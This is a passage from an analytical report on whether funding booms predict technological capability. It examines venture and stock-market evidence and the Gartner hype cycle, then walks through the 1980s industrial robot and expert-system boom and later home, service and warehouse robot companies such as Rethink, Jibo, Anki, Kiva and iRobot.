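The pattern appeared again when the pandemic began. In the four months after early March 2020, weekly early-stage deals were 34% lower than in the previous five months. The drop in each sector's venture deals was not clearly related to the drop in its share prices.

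The patent data cover only five American recessions, and the fall in top-cited patents is statistically modest. The study is also not fully independent support for the 2013 study, because Nanda worked on both and both rely on American patents. But the evidence on deals is strong. If investors retreat from biotechnology and consumer goods at about the same rate, a fall in early-stage robotics funding during a recession is little evidence that robots have disappointed (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). A fall in robotics funding while other sectors hold steady would be more informative.

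### Steep price rises and crashes

Share prices offer a longer record than venture deals. The economist Eugene Fama doubts that bubbles exist, in the sense of irrational price rises that reliably predict a fall. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) tested this view on American industries from 1926 to 2014. It identified 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by 100 percentage points.

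Fama was right about average returns. Over the next two years, the 40 industries returned about 0% on average, the same as the market. But in 21 cases the shares fell by 40% or more at some point in that period, which Greenwood and colleagues define as a crash. The other 19 gained 46% on average.

A randomly chosen industry had a 14% chance of such a crash in any two-year period. After a run-up the chance was 53%, a likelihood ratio of about 7. Crashes were more common after steeper rises, occurring in 80% of the 15 industries that had risen by at least 150%. Of a separate set of 107 run-ups across 31 countries, about half ended in a crash, compared with 24% of foreign sectors in general.

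A crash was more likely when prices had become more volatile, when the rise had accelerated, when companies had issued more new shares, and when the shares of young companies had outpaced those of old ones. Sales growth, the closest measure of customer demand, did not distinguish the American run-ups that crashed from those that did not.

The main limit is that the 40 cases include few separate events. Four of them are computer software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment in the late 1990s, all part of the internet boom. Greenwood and colleagues allow for this overlap in their statistics, but the evidence still comes from only a handful of historical booms.

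Car, chemical and electrical equipment shares all soared in the late 1920s and then crashed, but cars worked both before and after the crash. The study therefore gives good reason to expect large losses after a steep rise in share prices, but almost no reason to expect the machines to fail.

### The Gartner hype cycle

People who expect robots to recover after a crash often have in mind the "hype cycle", a curve on which Gartner, a technology research firm, charts new technologies. In Gartner's account, a well-publicised innovation sets off unrealistic expectations, interest fades when the technology inevitably falls short, and slower, more realistic progress follows. The five stages are the technology trigger, the peak of inflated expectations, the trough of disillusionment, the slope of enlightenment and the plateau of productivity. The plateau is always higher than the starting point.

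Used as a forecast, Gartner's curve implies that disappointment is a stage on the way to success. That is a strong claim and hard to test. Gartner draws every technology on the same curve, so its charts cannot by themselves show that technologies follow it. A fair test has to trace individual technologies over many years, including those that vanish, or use an outside measure of attention such as news coverage or scientific papers. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) compared the curve with publications on organic light-emitting diodes, which are used in screens, and found a rough match. It also noted that researchers had had little success in verifying the curve experimentally.

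Most tests that trace technologies through Gartner's records have found problems with its hype cycle. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in Gartner's databases and found inconsistencies. Michael Mullany, a venture investor, reviewed twenty years of the charts that same year, and his firm, Icon Ventures, said their predictions had held up "not that well."

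The Economist's *Free exchange* column extended Mullany's work in 2024, estimating that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole sequence from innovation to excitement, despondency and wide adoption. Many others become widely used without these swings. About six in ten technologies that fall into the trough never recover. If both estimates describe the same set of technologies, about half of all technologies enter the trough, made up of the 20% that recover and the 30% that do not.

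*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a sharply different count, a 2020 analysis by Kaivo-Oja in which most of 151 technologies passed through all five stages. The result probably depends a good deal on how loosely one fits the curve and on whether one counts technologies that drop off the charts, since leaving them out raises the share that recover. The Economist's figures look like the safer starting point because they explicitly include technologies that did not return. On those figures, a type of robot that falls out of fashion has about a 40% chance of recovering, before adjusting for what is known about that robot.

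### What carries over to robots

The findings about investors probably apply to robotics better than the findings about inventions do. Many robotics startups depend on the same kinds of venture funds, which raise money from the same kinds of institutions. But the 2013 study has no separate group for robotics. Industrial goods and materials, perhaps the nearest group, made up 309 of the 12,285 startups, while software and internet companies made up about a third. Lerner and Nanda warn in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* that venture capital suits only a very narrow band of technologies. A robot that needs a factory and years of testing may well fall outside that band. The results are also weak evidence about investment by carmakers, technology companies and governments, which paid for much of the robotics waves.

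Patents are a poor measure of capability in robotics. A company can patent a new gripper long before it can work a shift without help, and the improvements that make it reliable may be too small to patent, or the company may keep them secret. An IPO or a sale shows that someone would pay for the company, which is again a judgement about the future. None of the studies recorded intervention rates, hours of use or contract renewals.

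These studies are even weaker evidence of when a technology will become useful. Companies in the 2013 study that went public did so about four years after their first funding, and the patent counts cover only three years. If a robot took fifteen years to become useful, the company developing it could appear in such data as a bankruptcy, or as a successful IPO even though its product did not yet work. Timing is hard to predict even for prices, which anyone can observe daily. In the internet boom, the warning sign that Greenwood and colleagues used appeared 23 months before the peak in Germany and at the peak in Switzerland.

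## Industrial robots and expert systems in the 1980s

The factory robot boom is only one case, but forecasters published predictions of how many robots American factories would use in 1990, and a 1991 count shows how far off they were.

An industrial robot is a mechanical arm that a factory can reprogram for new tasks. Unimation, the first company to make them, installed one in the car industry in 1961 but had sold only 200 by 1970, according to *Programmable Automation Industries* (1984), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Interest grew when microprocessors made a robot's controls small and cheap. Friedrich's *The Robot Revolution* (1980), a cover story in Time magazine, put the cost of buying and running a typical robot at $4.80 an hour, while a factory worker often cost $15 to $20 an hour. More than 3,000 robots were then at work in the United States. Wall Street analysts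 expected sales to grow by about 35% a year, from $90 million in 1980 to more than $2 billion in 1990.

### Who paid for the boom

More than 50 firms entered the American robot business in the early 1980s, among them General Electric, IBM, Westinghouse and General Motors. Schatz (1983), in an MIT master's thesis, *The Strategic Evolution of the Robotics Industry*, found that some of the large companies wanted to sell whole automated factories and some wanted to automate their own. Schatz also thought that some entered because their old rivals had, so as not to "miss the boat".

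Laura Conigliaro, who followed robot companies for the stockbroker Prudential-Bache, said in Esquire's *Industrial Robots* (1983) that the major corporations gave the industry "that Good Housekeeping seal", an American magazine's mark of approval. But General Electric, IBM and Westinghouse all entered largely by licensing robot arms from Japanese and European makers. Their entry showed that they expected a market, but was weak evidence that they had learned anything new about what robots could do. This looks much like an information cascade, in which firms follow earlier entrants despite private doubts, although nobody has shown that the later entrants had such doubts.

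Westinghouse bought Unimation in late 1982 for $107 million. By Schatz's figures, Unimation had 32% of a market worth about $185 million, so the price was less than two years of the company's sales. Unimation's parent company, Condec, was losing money and needed cash, which may have kept the price down.

Investors were more willing to pay for small companies that made only robots. Automatix, which combined robot arms with cameras, started in 1979 with $6 million from backers that included Harvard and MIT. It went public in early 1983 and raised more than $20 million, although it had never made a profit. Prab Robots, which was profitable, sold shares in 1981 and was soon trading at 36.5 times its 1982 earnings. Schatz thought a few startups had designed their products more for the stock market than for customers.

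Investors could have known that the business was unprofitable. Conigliaro called it "profitless prosperity". The Office of Technology Assessment cited an industry participant who compared about $200 million of sales in 1982 with about $500 million of costs. It also cited a government survey in which robot makers reported losses from 1979 through 1983. By 1984 the industry widely expected a shakeout. Those who invested anyway may have been making a long-shot bet of the kind that option value explains, each hoping to own what several small firms called the "IBM of robotics".

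### General Motors' plan

GM mattered more than any investor because it was the largest buyer of robots. According to Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*, GM had lost $763 million in 1980, and its chief executive, Roger Smith, returned from a visit to a Toyota factory convinced that the company had to automate. In 1982 GM announced a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, with 4,000 robots. Tuck School of Business' *Why Smart Executives Fail* puts the cost of Smith's whole programme of new factories and car models at $40 billion to $45 billion. That is hundreds of times the robot industry's yearly sales, though only a small part of it can have been spent on robots.

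GM also published a plan for how many robots it would use for each task. Hunt and Hunt reproduced it in their 1983 study, *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*.

| Task | 1980 | 1985 (planned) | 1990 (planned) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welding | 138 | 1,700 | 2,700 |
| Painting | 47 | 650 | 1,500 |
| Assembly | 17 | 1,200 | 5,000 |
| Machine loading | 68 | 1,200 | 4,000 |
| Parts transfer | 32 | 250 | 800 |
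| Total | 302 | 5,000 | 14,000 |

Welding and painting robots made up 61% of GM's robots in 1980 but only 30% of the planned total. Most of the growth was to come from assembly and machine loading, which GM had barely begun to automate. GM planned to install three-quarters of its assembly robots after 1985, which Hunt and Hunt took as a sign that those robots depended on technology that did not yet exist.

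For a few years GM bought robots faster than it had planned. In September 1985 it expected to have about 10,000 installed or on order by the end of the year, twice the planned number, and it had raised its target for 1990 to more than 20,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Venture Now No. 1 in Robotics* (1985). Orders are usually better evidence of capability than funding, but GM's orders were weaker evidence than most. GM owned half of GMF Robotics, a joint venture with the Japanese company Fanuc, and accounted for about 70% of its business in 1984. It was also ordering thousands of robots before it had much experience of running them. The Office of Technology Assessment had heard of managers at several companies who demanded automation before anyone had found a use for it, and orders of that kind are closer to investments than to ordinary purchases.

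It is uncertain how many robots GM had in 1990. GM made up about 40% of the American robot market in the mid-1980s, according to Tech Monitor, and 40% of the 37,000 robots in the country in 1991 would be nearly 15,000. That is probably too high, because GM cut its purchases after 1985 and some of the 10,000 were only on order. GM may therefore have come close to its original plan, but to meet the later target of 20,000 it would have needed more than half the robots in the United States.

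### The forecasts for 1990

Hunt and Hunt collected five forecasts of the American operational stock, the number of robots installed and in use, and added their own. They estimated the stock at 6,800 to 7,000 at the end of 1982. In September 1991 the trade association's figure was 37,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race*. The last column below shows how fast the stock would have had to grow from 6,900 at the end of 1982 to reach each forecast by the end of 1990.

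| Forecaster | Forecast for 1990 | Forecast divided by 37,000 | Growth needed per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan Delphi survey | 150,000 | 4.1 | 47% |
| Engelberger, founder of Unimation | 150,000 | 4.1 | 47% |
| Conigliaro, Prudential-Bache | 122,000 | 3.3 | 43% |
| Aron, Daiwa Securities | 94,000–95,000 | 2.5–2.6 | 39% |
| Robot Institute of America, the trade association | 75,000–100,000 | 2.0–2.7 | 35–40% |
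| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | 1.4–2.7 | 28–40% |
| Reported in September 1991 | 37,000 | 1.0 | 21% |

Every forecast for the end of 1990 was too high, even though the count was taken about nine months later.

Not all of these totals come directly from the people named. The trade association published its own range, but Hunt and Hunt extrapolated Aron's total from sales forecasts for 1980, 1985 and 1990. Engelberger had predicted growth of 35% a year and possibly 40,000 sales in 1990. Sales growing at that rate to 40,000 add up to about 154,000, which is presumably the source of the 150,000. Conigliaro's total may also be a calculation.

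The Delphi figure is the least certain. A Delphi survey asks a panel of experts the same questions over several rounds, letting them revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. This one had 36 to 60 participants, as many as 90% of them from companies that used robots. They predicted the value of sales, which Hunt and Hunt converted to about 33,000 robots in the final year by assuming an average price of $30,000. At the 45% annual growth rate Hunt and Hunt list for the survey, that implies a stock of about 107,000, though their text says only "well over 100,000". A forecast of 107,000 would have been 2.9 times too high, but more accurate than Conigliaro's.

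Sales forecasts were less accurate than forecasts of the stock of robots. Conigliaro, Aron and the Delphi panel all expected 1990 sales of around $2 billion in 1980 dollars. Orders that year came to $517 million, or about $330 million in 1980 dollars, roughly a sixth of the forecast. The stock forecasts look better because the stock also includes robots sold when sales were still growing quickly.

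Hunt and Hunt came closest, and their reasoning was sound. They pointed out that new production methods usually spread slowly from one industry to the next, that few engineers knew how to install robots, and that companies wanted their money back in two or three years. They also considered the full cost of an installation. In one set of estimates they used, a machine-loading robot cost $55,000, but the total cost, including installation, was $125,000.

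Still, the stock fell well below the forecast minimum of 50,000. Slow economic growth does not explain the shortfall. The low forecast was based on growth of 2% a year and the high one on 3.5%, and the American economy grew by about 4% a year from 1983 to 1990.

Forecasts in the popular press were far less accurate than the analysts' forecasts. A Newsweek article that Hunt and Hunt criticised gave an estimate of 800,000 jobs in robot production by 1990. The American robot makers that survived employed 1,345 people in 1989.

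The United States had about 110,000 robots in around 2001, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robots Take Over Automotive Plant Floors*, so the trade association's upper forecast came true about ten years late. Jeff Burnstein, who joined the trade association in 1983 and later ran its successor, puts the delay at nearly twenty years. He told LaWell (2017), in *That Was Then*, that it took until 2005 for robot use to reach the level people had expected in the early 1980s.

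### Four good years

The forecasts held up at first. The trade association counted 20,625 robots shipped from 1983 to 1986. Adding these to the 6,900 already installed gives about 27,500 at the end of 1986, or growth of 41% a year, the rate most of the forecasts required. Over the next five years or so, growth averaged only about 6.5% a year. The 41% figure is probably a little too high, because it does not subtract robots that factories scrapped and includes some that went abroad or to schools, but these errors are too small to explain the slowdown.

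Sales forecasts also looked accurate at first. Schatz quoted a prediction that sales would reach $500 million in 1985 and pass $1 billion before 1990. The trade association put 1985 sales at between $443 million and $483 million, close enough that anyone checking at the end of that year would have had good reason to trust the forecast for 1990.

Estimates of how bad the slump was differ by source. The first and third series below appear in the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Robots: Ours Are Smarter; Theirs Sell Better* (1987), and Tech Monitor reported the second.

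| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trade association, shipments | 5,137 robots, $333 million | 6,209 robots, $443 million | 6,219 robots, $441 million |
| Trade association, "sales" | – | 6,748 robots, $483 million | 5,713 robots, $364 million |
| Commerce Department, shipments | 6,534 robots, $226 million | 5,466 robots, $276 million | 6,150 robots, $251 million |

The first two series are probably shipments and orders, since their totals for 1985 and 1986 combined are nearly equal (12,428 and 12,461 robots). If they are, orders fell by a quarter in 1986 while factories were still receiving robots they had ordered earlier, so the decline appeared in orders before it appeared in shipments.

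The Commerce Department seems to have counted only robots made in the United States, while the trade association's members also sold imported ones. In 1984, American-made robots were worth about $226 million and imports $88 million, for a total of $314 million, close to the association's figure of $333 million. The department also counted more machines than the association did that year, and their average price was about half as high, so it probably included small robots that the association left out.

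In 1991 the trade association said that orders had reached a record $517.4 million in 1990, up 33% from $388 million in 1985. Tech Monitor had earlier reported a 1985 figure $95 million higher. The association may have taken out orders that customers later cancelled, since GMF alone lost $90 million of orders from carmakers. Measured against Tech Monitor's figure, orders in 1990 were only 7% higher than in 1985, and about 12% lower after inflation.

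### Why welding worked and assembly did not

A welding robot in 1980 moved through a series of positions that an engineer had taught it, thousands of times a day. It could not see the car, so the factory had to hold each body in exactly the same place, which car plants already did. Friedrich described a Chrysler plant in Detroit where 50 robots worked on a welding line of a kind that had once needed 200 people, and where output had risen by almost 20% since the robots arrived. Painting suited robots for similar reasons, and using them also kept people away from the fumes.

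The Office of Technology Assessment counted 6,200 robots in American factories at the end of 1982. About 2,200 of them were welding, 600 were painting or finishing, and only 200 were doing assembly. Hunt and Hunt expected 9,200 to 23,800 assembly robots by 1990, so even their low estimate was 46 times the 1982 number.

Parts for assembly often arrive in a bin or at an angle, and they vary slightly. A robot has to find the part, grip it, and detect when it doesn't fit. Hunt and Hunt wrote that an assembly robot might have to put together 8 to 16 parts perfectly for 14 hours a day. If a robot handles each part correctly 99.9% of the time and completes one 12-part product every minute, it will spoil or jam about ten products in those 14 hours, and somebody must be there to deal with each one. If the success rate per part is 99%, the number rises to about 95. A robot can therefore look excellent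 in a short demonstration and still need help too often to be useful on a production line.

GM knew it needed better sensing. *Assembly and machine loading will dominate General Motors robotics programme* (1981), in the journal Industrial Robot, reported that the company was concentrating its research on sensing. In 1980, GM's camera system, Consight, could pick scattered parts off a conveyor belt, but too slowly for an assembly line. A rival system from the startup Machine Intelligence could tell nine objects apart against a brightly lit background. An executive at General Electric told Friedrich that he had looked at 20 vision systems and found none economical.

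Esquire reported in 1983 that most working robots were "blind and insensate", but that engineers were quickly perfecting vision and touch. In 1987, Fortune's *Invasion of the Service Robots* called progress on sight and hands "excruciatingly slow". After about ten years of work, Stanford researchers had a system that could recognise about two dozen objects, such as airplanes of different shapes, as members of one class. A project at the University of Utah and MIT had not produced a fully workable robot hand after seven years.

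Robots did succeed at some assembly jobs. In 1980, in a trial near Turin, a two-armed Italian robot called Pragma assembled compressor valves from twelve parts, at 320 an hour. By 1987 GM and Ford were using robots with cameras to fit windshields. These were narrow jobs that engineers had carefully prepared. But the 1990 forecasts depended on assembly robots that could move from product to product without years of such preparation, and those robots did not arrive. As late as 1991, the Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* listed welding, painting and handling materials as the main uses of robots in the car industry.

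Even the proven tasks could go wrong when a factory took on too much at once. GM spent $500 million on its Hamtramck plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985 with 260 robots and 50 automatic carts. *GM's Plants*, a University of Texas student project based on press reports, and its companion page describe robots that smashed cars, sprayed paint everywhere and dismembered one another. These secondhand stories may be exaggerated. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, a more measured source, also reported in 1987 that carmakers were struggling with the new technology and had cut their spending.

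The capabilities that worked best were therefore mostly ones that robots had before the boom. The money helped to spread them and make them cheaper. GMF said that a spot-welding robot cost about $120,000 before the company entered the market and $70,000 by 1985. GM and startups such as Automatix had promised a new capability, flexible assembly, but several years of unusually generous funding did not produce it.

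### The shakeout

By the spring of 1987, most of the well-known companies had stopped attending the industry's trade show in Chicago, including Cincinnati Milacron, Westinghouse, IBM, General Electric, Automatix and Prab. GMF's sales fell to $103 million that year. The company had hoped to reach $500 million by 1990 but reached $223 million.

The Commerce Department's assessment gives the fullest account of what happened to the manufacturers:

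- Shipments of American-made robots fell by a third, from $225.5 million in 1984 to $150.6 million in 1989, while imports doubled to $181.4 million.
- Imports supplied at least 63% of the market by 1989, and about 75% if one includes imported robots that American companies resold.
- The industry lost money in four of the five years from 1985 to 1989.
- Its investment fell from $22 million in 1986 to $6.5 million in 1989, when its factories were running at 54% of capacity.

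The department concluded that the United States was "nearly out of the industrial robot business". It blamed a slow home market and robots that were often too complicated and came with unrealistic promises about productivity. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago had made the same complaint in 1987, arguing that American engineers had put too much effort into imitating human abilities and too little into fitting existing robots into factories. American robot makers replied that their customers had been too conservative.

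Robot use kept growing while most of the American companies that investors had backed shrank, left the business or sold out. New orders rose to 1,236 in the third quarter of 1990, from 672 a year earlier, but imports filled more than 80% of them. A person who bought shares in American robot makers in 1983 could have lost money despite being right about welding robots. Pástor and Veronesi's model allows for a technology that spreads while its shares fall, but it does not predict that foreign companies will take most of the sales.

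### Japan

In 1991 Japan had 176,000 industrial robots, nearly five times as many as the United States, where they were invented. Friedrich estimated that in 1980 Japan had about 10,000 and the United States about 3,000. If the two Japanese counts used the same definition, Japan's stock grew by about 31% a year, a little below the 35% sales growth that Wall Street had expected in the United States.

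Part of Japan's lead over the United States in robot numbers came from how the two countries counted. Schatz notes that Japan's official definition of a robot included simple machines that repeat one fixed motion and arms that a person steers directly, which the American definition left out. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago also thought that many of Japan's robots were less sophisticated than American ones. But the United States also trailed Japan, Sweden, Germany and Italy in robots per production worker, and definitions probably can't explain all of that.

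Japanese factories had stronger reasons to buy robots because they were short of workers, while American ones could still hire unskilled labour fairly cheaply. From 1980 the Japanese government gave tax incentives to companies that bought robots, and it arranged for 24 robot makers and 10 insurance companies to set up a firm that leased robots cheaply to small manufacturers. The large home market brought down costs, and exports rose from about 4% of Japanese robot output in the late 1970s to 28% in 1984.

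Japanese companies were also more willing to use a simple robot that was available than to wait for a more capable one. This probably mattered a great deal, because a factory can often arrange for parts to arrive in the same position every time, and then the robot doesn't need vision. Much of the American money went to the harder problem of building robots that could see.

The American forecasters' larger mistake may have been about how quickly American companies would reorganise their factories around robots. American factories could and did buy Japanese robots, so the comparison with Japan makes it difficult to attribute the forecasting error only to an overestimate of what robots could do. Funding for robot makers was weak evidence of how quickly factories would reorganise, because the robot makers' customers made that decision.

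### Expert systems and Lisp machines

Artificial intelligence software also attracted heavy investment during these years. An expert system is a program that applies a large set of if-then rules, which programmers write after interviewing human specialists. The best-known success was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment began using in 1980 to check that customers' orders contained the right parts. Digital estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. Hundreds of companies started their own expert system projects.

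Governments also invested. Japan launched its ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason and hold conversations. The American military's research agency, DARPA, responded in 1983 with a programme that eventually cost about $1 billion.

Researchers from MIT founded Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. to sell computers designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI research. The machines worked well but often cost more than $50,000 each. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run Lisp fast enough for much less money, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year and Symbolics in 1993. Their failure is poor evidence about what the machines could do, since customers mostly left for cheaper computers that did the same job.

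Expert systems had limits similar to those of assembly robots. They did well on narrow problems that experts could describe completely, and badly on cases outside the rules. Large systems were also expensive to keep up to date, because a new rule could interfere with old ones. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without the conversational computers it had promised, and DARPA had begun cutting its AI spending several years earlier.

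Rule-based programs survived as a normal part of business software. They check loan applications, insurance claims and orders, though people don't usually call them artificial intelligence.

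## Home, service and warehouse robots from 2000 to 2021

After 2000, venture funds and technology companies replaced big manufacturers as the main backers of new robots, and the robots they promised were for small workshops, warehouses and homes rather than car plants. Several well-funded companies then collapsed publicly. Their collapses alone can't show whether funding predicted capability, because companies with less money may have failed just as often. The Roomba vacuum cleaner, Kiva's warehouse robots and Universal Robots' factory arms all sold well and provide a comparison.

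### Two arms for small factories

Rethink Robotics of Boston and Universal Robots of Denmark made collaborative robots, or cobots, and sold them to the same kind of customer. Cobots are arms safe enough to work beside people without a cage.

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, started Rethink Robotics with Ann Whittaker in 2008. The company promised a cheap robot that factory workers could teach new jobs without a programmer. It had raised $62 million by June 2012, before it sold any robots, and eventually raised $149.5 million, according to Crowe's *Inside the Rethink Robotics shutdown* (2018).

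In most robot arms, a motor turns each joint through a rigid gearbox. Rethink put a spring between the gearbox and the joint. The spring absorbs some of the shock if the arm hits someone, and the robot can calculate how hard it is pushing from how far the spring bends. The design also let Rethink use cheaper motors. But a springy arm is hard to stop at an exact point, and Rethink could not take the springs out without starting again. *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics*, from the American engineering society ASME, describes a Michigan metalworking firm that bought two of Rethink's Baxter robots in 2015 to load its machines, but the robots kept missing their target positions.

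Rethink had sold about 1,000 robots by September 2015, many of them to universities. Universal had sold more than 8,000 by the end of that year. Numatic Engineering, a Californian distributor, sold no Rethink robots in its first twelve months, then took on Universal's arms and sold 18 in a year. Universal sold more even though its arms started at nearly $50,000, while Rethink's later model, Sawyer, cost about $26,000 with accessories. Universal had a head start of several years, and distributors who had lost money on Rethink had a reason to blame the product. Still, customers' willingness to pay almost twice as much for the more precise arm is fairly strong evidence that the cheaper one could not do the work.

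Rethink's investors had the close access to the company that is supposed to make investment informative about capability. Paul Maeder, a mechanical engineer whose venture firm invested in 2010, sat on the board and thought the springs were a good idea. He later told ASME that they were "probably not the best idea in the world". In 2012, Brooks told an audience of engineers that Baxter was a poor choice for precise tasks and that it was unclear whether customers would value flexibility instead. Rethink raised more than half of its money after that year, including $18 million in August 2017. That investors kept funding it for so long weakens the argument that later rounds are better signals because investors stop funding failures.

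Teradyne, an American maker of test equipment, bought Universal Robots in 2015 for $284 million, plus up to $65 million if it met its targets. By then Universal had been selling robot arms for seven years and was profitable, with $38 million of revenue in 2014. The purchase was a good signal of the arms' capability, but it added little for anyone who could see the sales figures.

### Companions for the home

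Cynthia Breazeal, an MIT roboticist, founded Jibo in 2012 to sell a talking tabletop robot. She argued that a home robot should be a platform that could do many things for many people, unlike "niche robots that only vacuum or only clean your gutter". The Robot Report, a trade publication, reported that the company raised nearly $73 million, including about $3.5 million from crowdfunding. *Jibo Out of Business*, on the website Voicebot, gives a total of $61 million and cites a PitchBook valuation of $200 million in November 2016, ten months before the first customer received a robot.

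Soon after the crowdfunding campaign, Amazon introduced the Echo, a speaker that answered spoken questions and cost about 75% less than Jibo. Jibo went on general sale at $899 in October 2017. It could dance, tell jokes and recognise faces, but it did little that the Echo could not. The company laid off most of its staff the following June. One source told Xconomy that new funding had not materialised.

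Kuri, a small wheeled robot from Mayfield Robotics, lasted an even shorter time. The German engineering company Bosch had set up Mayfield in 2015, partly to test whether there was a market for home robots. Kuri cost about $700 and could patrol a house, send back video and play music. Quartz named it the best robot of a 2017 electronics show but grew suspicious when Mayfield heavily scripted its demonstrations and sent no robots to reviewers. Mayfield shipped some robots to customers, then stopped production in July 2018 and never delivered the latest batch. According to statements reprinted in *Kuri robot canceled and operations halted at Mayfield Robotics* (Crowe, 2018), no Bosch division wanted the business, and "many dozens" of outside companies also failed to reach a deal.

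Anki's closure was the most surprising, because people bought its robots. The company made Cozmo and Vector, palm-sized robots with expressive faces. It had sold more than 1.5 million robots by late 2018 and took in nearly $100 million in 2017, according to The Robot Report. Universal had made a profit on well under half that revenue. Anki had raised more than $200 million, according to Axios' *Failed consumer robot startup Anki shows challenge of kids' tech* (2019). It closed in 2019 after a late-stage deal with an investor fell through.

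Anki's robots worked as toys, but the company had begun to advertise Vector as "the robot to live with", and the novelty tended to wear off. IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri*, a guest article by a researcher who had studied under Breazeal, attributes this partly to the robots' limited conversation. They could answer one remark at a time but could not refer back to the previous day's conversation or connect it with the current one. The article compares them to the Newton, a handheld computer that Apple dropped in 1998, shortly before Palm did very well with similar devices. A few years later, other companies built AI chatbots that could converse fluently, so investors in home robots were right that fluent conversation was possible but did not fund the work that produced it.

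SoftBank, the Japanese technology group, did not need to persuade outside investors to fund its robots. It bought the French company Aldebaran in 2012 and in 2014 launched Pepper, a chest-high humanoid meant to serve customers and look after children. In December 2016, *How Well Did Our 2016 Robots and Markets Predictions Do?* (Demaitre, 2016) reported that Pepper was spreading in commercial use. But SoftBank was supporting sales by putting Peppers in its own phone shops, according to Nussey in *SoftBank shrinks robotics business, stops Pepper production*. Nussey's sources said that the robot was unreliable and limited, and that SoftBank had made only 27,000. At 198,000 yen ($1,790) each, the price given by Fortune (2021), all of them would have brought in about $48 million before any service fees. SoftBank stopped production in 2020 as unsold robots accumulated, and turned to products such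 as Whiz, which cleans floors.

### Google's eight acquisitions

In 2013 Google bought eight robotics companies within a few months. They included Boston Dynamics, which made walking robots largely for the American military; Schaft, a Japanese maker of humanoids; and Industrial Perception, which was developing a vision system for unloading trucks. Andy Rubin, who had led development of Google's Android phone software, ran the group and said it would begin with manufacturing jobs such as assembling electronics. VentureBeat reports an estimate of $50 million to $90 million for the purchases, though its article is inconsistent about how many there were.

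Rubin left in 2014. Robohub's *Stifled ambitions* (2017) reports that by October 2017 the group had produced research but no products. When Google made the purchases, the roboticist Brian Gerkey predicted that when a company like Google invests in robots, "others are likely to follow suit". Investment did grow very quickly from 2015 to 2017, according to Robohub. If the new investors took Google's purchases as a sign that the robots were nearly ready, they were copying a company whose own purchases had not led to a product. But they may have hoped only that another large company would buy them out, whether or not the robots were nearly ready.

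Schaft's robot won the first round of a DARPA contest in 2013 by doing jobs such as climbing ladders. SoftBank agreed to buy Schaft in 2017 but backed out, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed it the next year. VentureBeat argues that the reasons were "certainly" not technical. That seems too generous, because a robot could be the best of its kind and still be unable to do a job that anyone would pay for. Schaft withdrew from the second round, where the other robots' struggles showed how far such machines were from commercial viability, according to MIT Technology Review.

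Alphabet tried again with Everyday Robots. X, Alphabet's research laboratory, said that more than 100 prototypes were sorting rubbish, wiping tables and opening doors around its offices. Alphabet closed the project in 2023, when it had over 200 staff. According to The Robot Report, a former employee said the team could never decide whether it was doing research or building a product. Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* (2024) reports that the project's former head, Hans Peter Brondmo, has argued that such work takes longer than venture investors have usually been willing to wait. Google's researchers used the robots to train some of the early robot foundation models, so the closure does not mean the money was wasted.

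Boston Dynamics is still in business, but it has relied on three successive owners. Google sold it to SoftBank in 2017, and the carmaker Hyundai bought a controlling stake in 2021. Boston Dynamics lost 528 billion won (about $390 million) in 2025 and had not yet deployed its Atlas humanoid at scale in September 2026, according to KSL's *IPO for humanoid robot maker Boston Dynamics unlikely in 2027, executive says* (2026), a Reuters report. In July 2026 Hyundai agreed to buy SoftBank's remaining stake of roughly 10% for a reported 500 billion won, which implies about 5 trillion won for the whole company. Market estimates run from 50 trillion to 100 trillion won, ten to twenty times as much. Unless an older agreement fixed the sale price, this gap reflects a large disagreement about what the company is worth.

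### Robots that did one thing

iRobot introduced the Roomba in 2002, twelve years after Brooks and two MIT graduates founded the company. The early models had no map of the room. They drove about, turned when they bumped into something and backed away from stairs. This was enough because a missed patch of floor costs almost nothing. If a robot misses a given patch at random on one run in five and runs every day, the chance of missing it three days in a row is under 1%. A factory arm that misses one part in five is useless.

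Kiva's robots drive under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker, who picks out the item by hand. Markers on the floor guide the robots, and people stay out of the area where the robots drive. The design leaves the hardest part, recognising and gripping thousands of different objects, to the worker. Kiva sold the system to retailers until Amazon bought the company for $775 million in 2012 and kept the robots for its own warehouses. Amazon already owned two online shops that used the robots, so it could judge the system as a customer. Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in 2025, although that total includes several later designs.

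This comparison is weakest on how much money iRobot, Kiva and Universal Robots raised before their robots worked, because accounts of the failures give detailed funding totals, while accounts of the successes tend to give sales and purchase prices. The largest sums clearly came late. iRobot went public in 2005, three years after the Roomba went on sale, and the robots made by Kiva and Universal Robots were already in use when Amazon and Teradyne bought the companies. But this doesn't show that the successful robots were cheap to develop.

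iRobot's later history shows how little a robot's success can do for the shareholders. It has sold more than 50 million home robots, according to Bondoro's *iRobot*, a summary of its bankruptcy case. Amazon agreed to buy the company in 2022 but dropped the deal in early 2024 after European regulators objected. Meanwhile, Chinese rivals were selling good robot vacuums for less. By December 2025, iRobot owed about $161 million to Picea, the Chinese company that made most of its robots. A Picea subsidiary had also taken over a loan on which iRobot owed $191 million, Bloomberg Law's *Carlyle Sells Debt of Roomba Maker as Bankruptcy Risks Loom* (2025) reported.

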